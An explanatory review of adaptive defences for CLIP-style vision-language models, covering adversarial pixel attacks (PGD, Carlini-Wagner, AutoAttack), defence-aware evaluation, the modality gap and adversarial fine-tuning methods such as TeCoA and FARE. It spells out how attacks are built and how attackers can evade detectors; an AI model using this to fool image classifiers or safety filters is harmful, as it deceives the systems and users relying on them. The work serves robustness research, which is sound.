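# Adaptive defences for vision-language models in shared image-text embedding spaces

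## How image-text models are attacked, and what an adaptive defence is

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together. One kind converts an image and a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how similar the vectors are. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. Another kind writes text about images. LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, is a common research example, and it uses a CLIP encoder to process the pictures. Developers also build image search, object detection and segmentation on CLIP, often without retraining it. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReACT-CLIP* that, because of this reuse, one altered image can mislead every application that shares the encoder.

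An attacker changes an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that CLIP matches the image with the wrong text. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Some defences retrain the model in advance and then treat every image alike, while adaptive defences respond to each image as it arrives. They typically examine how the image's vector behaves, then correct the image, the vector or the text prompts.

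### How CLIP classifies an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Both embeddings are in a shared space, where matching images and texts should lie close together.

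Training used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, split into batches of N pairs. Each batch has N² possible pairings between its images and texts, of which only N are real. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairings score higher and the false ones lower. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which gives just over a billion possible pairings.

The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1 before comparing, so the cosine equals the dot product.

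A model trained this way can sort images into classes without having seen labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the prompt whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. A class name alone can be ambiguous ("boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete), and Radford's team gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, by putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

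To turn cosines into probabilities, CLIP applies a softmax with a temperature T:

p(k | x) = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sₖ is the cosine between image x and the prompt for class k. The temperature controls how sharply the formula favours the highest cosine. CLIP learned it during training, starting from 0.07, and the designers set a floor of 0.01 to keep training stable.

If a photograph of a cat has a cosine of 0.28 with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 with "a photo of a dog", dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28 and 25. The odds are exp(3), about 20 to 1, so CLIP gives "cat" about 95% and "dog" about 5%. At a temperature of 0.07, the same cosines would give 61% and 39%, because temperature changes the confidence but not the ranking.

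Everything therefore hangs on a difference of 0.03. Lower the cat cosine to 0.264, raise the dog cosine to 0.266, and CLIP answers "dog". Push them to 0.24 and 0.29 and it answers "dog" with 99% confidence, because the low temperature magnifies the wrong answer just as it magnified the right one. In angles, the original difference is under two degrees: the image embedding stands at 73.7 degrees from one prompt and 75.5 from the other. (Even a correct match sits at a wide angle because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.)

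### The attack

The usual attacker starts from an image x with true label y and looks for a change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible within a limit:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

L is normally the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x + δ), which grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. For the cat photograph, it starts at 0.05 and passes 0.69 when "dog" becomes more probable than "cat". The limit ε is the attack budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written as a fraction of the pixel range. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each value change by up to one level, and 4/255 by up to four. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit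 of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

A rough calculation shows why so little is enough. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size for the CLIP models in most of these tests, contains 150,528 values. Suppose the attacker moves each value by 1/255 in whichever direction helps the attack. These changes add up to about 590 units, where one unit is the full range of a single value, from black to full brightness. To shift the cosine difference by 0.03, each unit has to contribute only 0.00005 on average. Real networks are not linear, so this is only an approximation, but it explains why random noise has much less effect, since its many small contributions mostly cancel. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 61.6% on ordinary test images from 16 datasets after adding random noise of up to 4/255, against 61.5% without the noise.

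The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign tells whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
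3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction of that sign.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a pixel value of 120 can reach 124 after four steps in the same direction. A fifth step would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. "PGD-10" means ten rounds of stepping and projecting.

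To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible change to an image, Mądry's team restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can still fail, because a fixed step size can stall the search and the cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. On one classifier, PGD achieved almost nothing until Croce and Hein divided the model's output scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged. A model may therefore withstand PGD only because the attack was badly tuned.

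Two other attacks are common in the literature. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, and optimises the margin between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of a different design, one of which needs no gradients. The tester has no settings to choose. Papers on CLIP often run only part of AutoAttack. *Robust CLIP* (2024) uses the two PGD versions, and *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single attack, so readers need to check which attacks "AutoAttack" refers to in a results table.

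### Undefended CLIP under attack

Papers in this field report both clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports both for CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, using PGD-10 at a budget of 1/255 as the attack.

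| Dataset | Content | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 87.4 | 1.0 |
| Food101 | dishes | 83.9 | 0.7 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 85.7 | 14.7 |

Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level is enough to ruin the classifier. The classifier holds up best on Caltech101, perhaps because the classes there look less alike than two breeds of terrier or two model years of a car. These numbers match, to the first decimal, those that Xing and colleagues published a year earlier, so the two sets probably count as one measurement. The earlier paper's tests are broader. Across its 16 datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 2.7% at 1/255 and to 0.09% at 4/255, again under PGD-10. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two possible answers, CLIP's accuracy fell from 52%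 to 0.08% at 1/255. Random guessing would score 50%, so the attack is steering the embedding to the wrong side of the decision nearly every time, rather than only erasing information.

Wang and colleagues later found similar results on a different model, CLIP ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into finer patches. Their PGD-10 attack at 1/255 reduced ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 0.6%, and average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 1.0%. Under the stronger pair of attacks in *Robust CLIP*, undefended CLIP failed completely at both budgets tested.

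### Fixed and adaptive defences

A fixed defence uses the same parameters and settings for every input. The main example is adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers generate attacked images and train the encoder to handle them. The encoder doesn't change after that, so it processes an ordinary photo and a heavily attacked image in the same way.

An adaptive defence responds to each input by changing the input, its embedding, the prompt or the defence's own settings. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) sorts such defences for ordinary image classifiers by what they alter. Input purification alters the image before the model sees it. Model adaptation instead alters the model's parameters or internal activations while the model processes the image.

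Input purification and model adaptation both carry over to CLIP. Xing and colleagues' TTC purifies the input by adding a small counter-perturbation to the image, computed to push the embedding away from where the attack left it. Prompt-based methods such as R-TPT, which numerically adjusts the text prompts for each image, count as model adaptation. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier from the prompts, so changing the prompts changes those weights.

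CLIP also offers a third place to intervene, the image embedding itself. *ATAC* (2025) accordingly divides test-time defences for CLIP into image-side, prompt-side and latent-side, where "latent" refers to the embedding. Strictly, an embedding is the last activation of the image encoder, and Croce's team would count its correction as model adaptation. It deserves separate treatment because it touches neither the pixels nor the encoder nor the prompts. A common form, which the method AOM introduced, is

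corrected embedding = f + α · (a − f)

where f is the embedding of the incoming image and a is a noise-averaged anchor, the mean embedding of several noisy copies of that image. With α = 1 the defence replaces the embedding by the anchor. With α above 1 it moves past the anchor along the same line. Nothing here requires gradients. The version in *ReACT-CLIP* needs 14 passes through the image encoder per picture, whereas counter-perturbations and prompt updates require the defender to run an optimisation for each image.

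Fu and Zhang group defences differently, into training-time defences, test-time adaptation and training-free methods. Their grouping is based on when, if ever, parameters change, which is useful for estimating how much compute a defence needs. It puts R-TPT and TTC in separate classes even though both respond to the individual image.

The line between fixed and adaptive defences is not sharp either. AOM computes a new anchor for every image but uses the same noise level and the same α for all of them. Malik and colleagues consider this the weak point of most existing methods, which adapt the direction of the correction to each image but fix its strength in advance. A fixed strength may be too weak to counter a strong attack or strong enough to damage clean images. Many adaptive defences therefore include a gate, a rule that uses a measured score to decide whether to correct an input. Backdoor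 as Probe combines the two approaches. It edits one layer of the encoder once, for all inputs, so that attacked images produce a strong response there, and then alters only the images whose response exceeds a threshold.

### What the attacker knows

In this literature, "adaptive" describes both defences and attacks. An adaptive defence responds to each input image, while an adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. A paper can therefore truthfully report that its adaptive defence withstood every attack tested, even if none of those attacks was adaptive. Calling attackers "defence-aware" or "defence-unaware" is clearer.

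A defence-unaware attacker has full access to the underlying model but does not know what defence the operator has added. If h is plain CLIP and g is the whole system, including the defence, this attacker maximises L(h(x + δ), y), and the tester then feeds the resulting image to g. A defence-aware attacker maximises L(g(x + δ), y), and so can look for changes that do not trigger the gate or that survive the correction.

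The term "white-box" is commonly used for attackers with different levels of access. Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has all of CLIP's weights and gradients but no access to the operations the end user performs at test time. For Croce and colleagues, white-box access also includes the defence itself and any auxiliary models, but not the state of the random number generator. They re-tested nine adaptive defences and found no significant gain over fixed ones.

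Assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence can be realistic, since CLIP's weights are public, so anyone can prepare an attack against them, while an operator may keep a defence private. But that protection lasts only as long as the secret, and these defences are published, often with code. An attacker who knows about the defence can always submit the image that an unaware attacker would have made, so the aware attack at its strongest leaves accuracy equal or lower, and robust accuracy against an unaware attacker is best read as an upper bound.

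Most figures in the field are upper limits of this sort. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, describe the standard evaluation setting as one where attackers unaware of the defence attack the undefended model. The appendix to *ReACT-CLIP* states that its own attacker optimises against plain CLIP and does not know the noise levels, the correction strength or the threshold. It lists six earlier methods whose reported results follow the same convention: TTC, AOM, Defend-CLIP, DOC, MAC and R-TPT.

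Papers that use the same attacker, model and budget can still count robust accuracy differently. Many attack every test image, while others attack only those that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, since the rest are already wrong without an attack. Malik and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects the measured accuracy of defences that correct the embedding. PGD computes its changes from the true label, so the push it gives an embedding contains information about the direction of the true class. A correction that reverses the push can therefore move an image into the right class even if CLIP misclassified it before the attack. When the researchers attacked every image with a defence-unaware PGD attack and tried a range of correction strengths, measured robust accuracy over 12 datasets reached 85.3% at a budget of 16/255, although the same CLIP model scored 66.5% on clean images.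 At Defend-CLIP's published settings the distortion was far smaller, 3.7% at 1/255 and 4.5% at 4/255, but still large enough to reorder a close ranking. When the researchers counted only images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack, no setting exceeded 66.5%.

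## Measuring the shape of the shared embedding space

A defence that reads or corrects embeddings has to fit the model it protects, because models differ in how they arrange images and texts. Before choosing one, an operator should measure how far apart the image and text embeddings lie (the modality gap), how tightly each group clusters, and how far apart the class texts are. Recent work treats the modality gap as a weakness that a defender can repair in a few lines of code. The repair makes a model steadier under noise but does not stop an attack on the image. The distances between class texts matter more for stopping such an attack.

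### The gap and the cones

To measure the gap, embed a few thousand images and texts from the intended application, rescale every embedding to length 1, and average each group. The gap vector is

g = mean text embedding − mean image embedding

and its length is the usual measure of the gap. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, report a length of 0.47 for a model trained with CLIP's loss on MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs. Matching images and captions in that model had an average cosine of 0.34, an angle of about 70 degrees.

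The direction in which image and text embeddings vary most accounts for nearly all of the distance between their means. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) computed this direction for pooled image and text embeddings from CLIP and from SigLIP, a similar model by Google. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, it captured 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the means, and position along it separated images from texts without error. The images also vary little along the gap. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) measured their standard deviation along it in CLIP ViT-B/32 as 5.3% of the distance between the means.

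Still, the gap accounts for only part of the distance between an image and its own caption. In Grassucci's model, the squared distance between matching embeddings averages 2 − 2 × 0.34 = 1.32. The squared length of the gap is 0.22, about a sixth of that, and the rest differs from pair to pair.

Image and text embeddings are apart even before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce two different cones. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) initialised CLIP 50 times and embedded 5,000 images and texts each time. The distance between the two groups was much larger than the distances within them. Liang and colleagues described this "cone effect" in 2022 and attributed the gap to it.

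### Why training leaves the gap open

Contrastive training can leave a gap between image and text embeddings. The loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with its caption's, which would close the gap, but it is already close to zero once each embedding's nearest neighbour in the other group is its own partner. This can happen with the two groups far apart. Chowers and colleagues explain why gradient descent tends to stop before closing the gap.

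Each training step pulls an image towards its own caption and pushes it away from captions in general. Let Sᵢ be the sum, over all texts, of the softmax probability that the text matches image i. The probabilities for one text add up to 1, and there are as many texts as images, so Sᵢ averages 1. When each group is tightly clustered, the net pull on image i along the gap is proportional to

(1 − Sᵢ) × (distance between the groups)

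Early in training, images slightly nearer to the texts have Sᵢ above 1 and so move away from them, while images slightly further away have Sᵢ below 1 and move closer. The images and the texts each flatten until they have almost no variation along the gap (Theorem 3.1). Later, when each image matches its own caption and hardly any other, every Sᵢ is close to 1 and the pull along the gap vanishes. Training continues to align images and texts in all other directions, but the gap remains (Theorem 3.2). In the ideal case, the same vector separates every image from its caption and is orthogonal to the variation within both groups.

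Theorem 3.2 requires every Sᵢ to remain exactly 1. In the team's simulations, this held approximately in the later stages but not at the start, and the gap closed at temperatures of 1 or more. In real models, the gap vector is nearly orthogonal to the variation within each group, which is consistent with the theory. The theory fits less well with the one-sixth figure above, which shows that the displacement between image and caption is far from identical across pairs.

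Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, instead attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which image and text embeddings each occupy only some of the available dimensions. They prove that the loss favours a zero gap even when the embeddings remain in cones. But if images and texts lie in two different hyperplanes, the gap can shrink only to the smallest angle between those hyperplanes. Chowers's team responds with two simulations, one that began without any collapse and ended with a gap, and another that began fully collapsed and ended without one. The results are compatible because gradient descent could move the simulated embeddings out of their starting plane, whereas Yi's theorem covers only embeddings that stay in it.

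The cone explanation has a harder time accounting for a result from Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical starting weights, so there was no gap at first, and trained them to match altered views of the same handwritten digit. A gap of 0.75 opened at a temperature of 0.01, compared with only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. In the simulations by Chowers's team, which moved the embeddings directly without an encoder, a gap that started at zero stayed at zero.

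The difference probably comes from matching errors, which real encoders never fully eliminate. At a low temperature T, a wrong match adds roughly (highest wrong cosine − right cosine) / T to the loss. Training can reduce this loss without correcting the match by squeezing all the cosines towards their average, which packs the texts into a tight cluster away from the image. CLIP's temperature falls to about 0.01 during training, so both the loss and the starting cones probably contribute to its gap. Some researchers also attribute the gap to captions that omit most of what an image shows, or to training that ends too early.

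### Moving the texts across the gap

Whatever its cause, an operator can close much of the gap after training by moving all the texts towards the images. Suppose v is a vector with the same dot product c with every text tₖ, which makes it orthogonal to all differences between texts. After a shift of αv, the squared distance from image u to text k is

‖u − (tₖ + αv)‖² = ‖u − tₖ‖² − 2αv·u + 2αc + α²‖v‖²

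Only the first term on the right depends on k. The shift changes all distances by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the nearest (Theorem 3.5).

In this example, the texts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the image is (0.6, 0.4, 1), and the third axis represents the gap. The vectors are not all of length 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The shift moves both texts by 1 along the third axis, and the noise moves the first text by −0.25 along the same axis.

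| Case | Squared distance to first text | Squared distance to second text | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, before the shift | 1.32 | 1.72 | first |
| No noise, after the shift | 0.32 | 0.72 | first |
| Noise, before the shift | 1.88 | 1.72 | second |
| Noise, after the shift | 0.38 | 0.72 | first |

Before the shift, the noise increases the distance along the third axis from 1 to 1.25, which adds 0.56 to its square. After the shift, the noise increases it from 0 to 0.25, which adds only 0.06.

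Theorem 3.4 generalises the example. Let u be the image's position relative to the midpoint between the two texts, and let w = t₁ − t₂. The image is nearer to the first text if u·w is positive. If the midpoint stays fixed, independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate of both texts changes this score by a random amount with variance 2σ²‖u‖². Moving the texts along the gap does not change u·w but shortens ‖u‖, so noise is less likely to flip the answer. In the example, where the score is 0.2 and σ = 0.1, this move reduces the standard deviation of the change from 0.143 to 0.020 and the chance of a flip from about 8% to almost zero.

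In real models the gap is not exactly orthogonal to the texts, so Chowers and colleagues first remove the part that is not:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

The columns of V are the principal components of the class texts, the directions along which those texts vary. The operator then subtracts g′ from every text. In the example, g is (−0.1, 0.1, −1) and the texts vary only along (1, −1, 0). The projection removes (−0.1, 0.1, 0) from g and leaves g′ = (0, 0, −1), and subtracting g′ gives the shift in the table. Subtracting all of g would put the image at the same distance from both texts, so the distances would no longer identify the class.

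Skipping the projection also reduces accuracy in practice. Sharma and Saxena shifted image embeddings by a fixed amount along the dominant direction. Class text embeddings differ slightly in position along this direction, so the shift favoured some classes over others. It changed 27% of predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.71% to 58.65%.

The shift helps only if the operator compares embeddings by distance. CLIP normally uses the dot product, in which case the shift adds the same number to every class score, with or without noise. In the example, the noisy first text scores 0.35 against the winning text's 0.40 before the shift, and 1.35 against 1.40 after it, so it still loses.

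### Results under noise

Chowers's team defines robustness as the share of predictions that stay the same when noise is added. This differs from robust accuracy because a wrong prediction that stays the same still counts.

In the first experiments, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings of several models and tested them on zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images. Robustness rose as they closed the gap and fell as they widened it, while clean accuracy did not change. However, the exact projection can leave little of the gap to close. For example, a thousand class texts in a 512-dimensional space may vary in every dimension, which makes g′ zero. The team therefore proposes a looser version that ignores directions in which the texts hardly vary. On ImageNet and MSCOCO, one setting of this version raised robustness by around 10% and lowered accuracy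 by less than 1%.

Quantisation, which stores each number at lower precision to save space, gave a similar result. Models with a smaller gap kept more of their answers after rounding image and text embeddings to a limited number of levels. Rounding errors do not always average to zero, so minimising the gap between the rounded embeddings worked better than minimising the gap between the originals.

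Rephrasing fits Theorem 3.4 least well. Changing "a photo of a" to "an image of" shifts many class texts in a similar way, so the noise is strongly correlated and lies almost entirely within the text subspace, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, when the team swapped in other correct answers and random wrong ones on the visual questions, accuracy was higher with the gap closed. This does not confirm the theorem, but it suggests that the method is useful beyond the conditions of the proof.

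### Side effects of closing the gap

The effect on other tasks depends on how one closes the gap. Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on classification, on ordinary retrieval (finding the caption for an image, or the image for a caption) and on mixed retrieval, where images and texts compete in one index. The table shows each operation's change from the original embeddings. Mean recall and NDCG@10 measure ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

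| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Ordinary retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position along the dominant direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the dominant direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each group's full mean, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

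Ordinary retrieval gets worse every time, but mixed retrieval improves every time because the original embeddings rank nearly every text above every image for a text query, and nearly every image above every text for an image query.

Retraining has mixed effects too. Grassucci and colleagues added loss terms that cut the gap on MSCOCO from 0.47 to 0.03. V-measure, which scores how well clusters match the true categories, rose from 12.98 to 23.63, but the share of queries whose top result was correct fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. Mager and colleagues closed the gap by raising the temperature to 0.70 while fine-tuning CLIP, but ImageNet accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The lower accuracy seems to be due more to the high temperature than to closing the gap, because when they instead mixed a few image-image and text-text pairs into the false pairings, the gap shrank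 from 0.88 to 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy was 54.0%.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that a smaller modality gap reduced a text-generating LLaVA model's average rate of unsafe answers by 5.6%.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that the gap is useful because some dimensions carry mainly visual information and others mainly linguistic information. They scored each dimension by the image's share of its total activation, then deleted the 426 most image-dominated dimensions from a large CLIP model. Accuracy on an image classification task fell from 77.6% to 75.0%. Deleting 426 random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%, so this test shows only slight specialisation.

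### How far an attacker has to move an image

Chowers's team did not test any optimised attacks on pixels. Closing the gap protects against errors in the texts, but their Theorem 3.5 implies that it would not stop such an attack. The theorem applies to any image embedding, including one that an attacker has already moved, so if the wrong text is nearest before the gap is closed, it is still nearest afterwards.

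For an attack on the image, what counts is the distance from its embedding to the boundary between two classes. With texts of length 1, this is

d = (s₁ − s₂) / ‖t₁ − t₂‖

where s₁ and s₂ are the image's cosines with the two texts. The cat photograph from the previous section had cosines of 0.28 and 0.25. If the prompts for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, they are 0.447 apart and d is 0.067. The attacker has to turn the embedding by less than four degrees.

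If an image differed from its class text only by the gap, its d would be half the distance between the texts, or 0.22 here. Classes with nearly identical prompts therefore leave little margin even for a well-matched image. An operator can find these classes without images by computing the distance between every pair of class prompts (499,500 pairs for ImageNet's thousand classes). Some training methods widen these margins, and rewording or merging a few classes may help where the application allows it. How far a given attack budget moves an embedding depends on the encoder, so the operator also has to measure that by attacking some sample images.

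### Where attacked images go

Sawai and Zhou measured where attacked images fall along the gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP ViT-B/32. They scored each embedding by its cosine similarity to the average text embedding minus its cosine similarity to the average image embedding. Clean images scored about −0.46 and the target texts about +0.52. When an attack pushed an image towards a chosen text, the image's score moved towards the text side as it matched that text more closely. Clean images vary so little along the gap that this shift should be easy to detect.

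A defender should not rely on it, though. The attack had a budget of 32/255, far above the usual 1/255 or 4/255, and it aimed at a specific text, unlike ordinary PGD. Sawai and Zhou also built attacks that kept the average score at −0.46 and still produced the chosen class every time.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, state that attacks push image embeddings away from the text subspace, the set of directions that the class texts span. They attacked CLIP ViT-B/32 with defence-unaware PGD-10 at 1/255 and found that the images' similarity to their correct texts fell. Projecting the attacked embeddings onto the main 256 directions of the text subspace restored the similarity to its original level.

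That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. For a text embedding inside the subspace, the projection shortens the image vector without changing its dot product with the text. The cosines for right and wrong classes therefore all rise by the same factor, and their ranking stays the same. Any benefit has to come from the parts of the text embeddings that lie outside the 256 directions. The paper's own comparison fits this explanation. Under PGD, the projection added at most slightly more than 3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and its variants, while the complete method raised ImageNet from 1.1% to 50.0%. Most of the gain came from comparing several versions of the image with several descriptions of each class.

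Projection also discards information that other tasks may need. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, projected image embeddings onto directions derived from class names. This helped classification but harmed performance on tasks such as recognising the time of day.

A more direct test subtracts the clean embedding from the attacked one and splits the difference into a part along g′, a part in the span of the differences between class text embeddings, and a remainder. Only the second part can change the predicted class. Movement along g′ or in the remainder is a by-product that may help a detector, but a defence-aware attacker can try to suppress it.

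## Starting from a fixed defence: adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning, the main fixed defence, retrains the image encoder so that a given pixel change moves an embedding less, or so that images lie further from the boundary between classes. An adaptive defence can build on the resulting encoder. The encoder remains somewhat robust even against attackers who have its weights, but it is less accurate on clean images, and its robustness drops quickly once attacks exceed the strength it can handle.

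### Three training objectives

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, matches attacked images to the texts of their classes. It needs labelled images, usually from ImageNet. For each one, PGD searches for the most damaging change δ within the budget ε, and training then adjusts the encoder φ to reduce the loss on the attacked image:

minimise over φ: Σᵢ max −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ), where |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

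The training loss turns the embeddings of attacked images towards their own class text and away from the other class texts in the training set, which widens the margins between those classes. It ignores all other texts, so images of classes outside the training set can end up near the wrong texts. *Robust CLIP* points out that training can also change the lengths of embeddings arbitrarily, because cosine similarity ignores length. This doesn't affect CLIP's own classifications, but it can affect models such as LLaVA, which use the embeddings without normalising them.

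PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's text loss, which pulls images towards their classes, and adds two terms that hold the encoder closer to CLIP's original arrangement. *TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these terms as constraints from the pre-trained model and from clean samples.

FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* introduced, uses neither labels nor texts:

minimise over φ: Σᵢ max ‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², where |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

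Here φ₀ is the frozen original encoder. Training pulls the embedding of each attacked image back to the original CLIP embedding of the clean image. The margins between classes stay roughly the same, and the robustness comes from shrinking the region of the embedding space an attacker can reach. The modality gap should also stay about the same, whereas after TeCoA an operator has to measure the space again. Because FARE preserves the lengths of embeddings as well as their directions, its encoder can replace the original in LLaVA without further training.

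*Robust CLIP* proves that if an embedding still moves by a fraction r of its length, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2r. In the first section, the cat photograph's cosine with "cat" was 0.03 higher than its cosine with "dog". Since the first could fall by 2r while the second rises by 2r, the theorem guarantees the right answer only if r is below 0.0075. Most movements do less harm than this worst case, but FARE has to keep embeddings almost still to guarantee the right answer for classes this close.

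*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Plain CLIP's clean scores suggest that the model was ViT-B/32. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust, in per cent.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Food101 | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 59.1 / 1.5 | 83.8 / 6.9 | 52.1 / 0.3 |
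| TeCoA | 58.7 / 41.5 | 47.3 / 27.3 | 26.6 / 13.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 60.2 / 38.9 | 61.3 / 31.1 | 40.5 / 16.7 |
| FARE | 57.9 / 29.8 | 67.0 / 32.1 | 45.1 / 17.4 |

The results are consistent with the geometry. TeCoA is the most robust of the three on ImageNet, whose class texts it was trained on, and loses almost no clean accuracy there. It loses nearly half its clean accuracy on dishes and car models, which need finer distinctions than ImageNet's classes. FARE is almost 12 points less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet but more accurate on both of the other datasets, with and without an attack.

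In *Robust CLIP*, adversarial training took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, using two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. The perturbation budget used in training determines much of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the paper's tests of FARE encoders inside LLaVA, raising this budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the average clean score on four tasks from 71.1 to 65.0 and raised the score under direct attack at 4/255 from 20.1 to 26.3.

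### Fitting the training to the space

These methods treat every pair of classes alike, although some class texts are much closer together than others. Ma and colleagues attacked a TeCoA encoder at 8/255 and found that the wrong class outscored the right one by a smaller margin when their texts were more similar (a correlation of −0.69). Much of this follows from geometry, since an image's cosine similarities with two nearby texts cannot differ by much.

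TIMA therefore sets a separate margin for each pair. If plain CLIP already scores a rival class close to the right one, the right class must beat that rival by at least

m × (1 − cosine between the two class texts)

If an image's embedding matched its class text exactly, its similarity to that text would exceed its similarity to another class's text by 1 − the cosine between the two texts. The rule requires the same fraction m of that lead for every such pair. With m = 0.2, "cat" and "dog" prompts with a cosine of 0.9 need a lead of 0.02, while a pair with a cosine of 0.6 needs 0.08. Ma and colleagues describe the margin as larger for more similar classes, but their formulas make it smaller. The formulas are the better guide because they match the measured pattern and never require a lead that close classes cannot reach.

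TIMA also moves the class texts apart. An earlier method, LAAT, did this too, but disturbed relationships that CLIP had learned, such as the closeness of "cat" and "dog". TIMA adds a term that keeps predictions on clean images close to those made with the original texts. Ma's team trained ViT-B/32 encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes, using PGD at 1/255. TIMA's average clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher than TeCoA's, and its robust accuracy under PGD was 4.7 points higher at 1/255 and 13.3 points higher at 8/255. The larger gain at 8/255 suggests that wider margins help against attacks stronger than those used in training.

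Classes also belong to broader classes. A taxi, for example, is a kind of car. Dong and colleagues aimed attacks at the broader classes and found that TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE encoders resisted these attacks poorly. The encoders also misclassified many of the altered images at the level of the narrow class.

Their remedy places embeddings in a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Narrow classes lie near the edge. The method represents a broad class by averaging its members' embeddings, which produces a point nearer the centre. During training, PGD attacks all levels of the hierarchy at once, with less weight on the broader ones. With four levels, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

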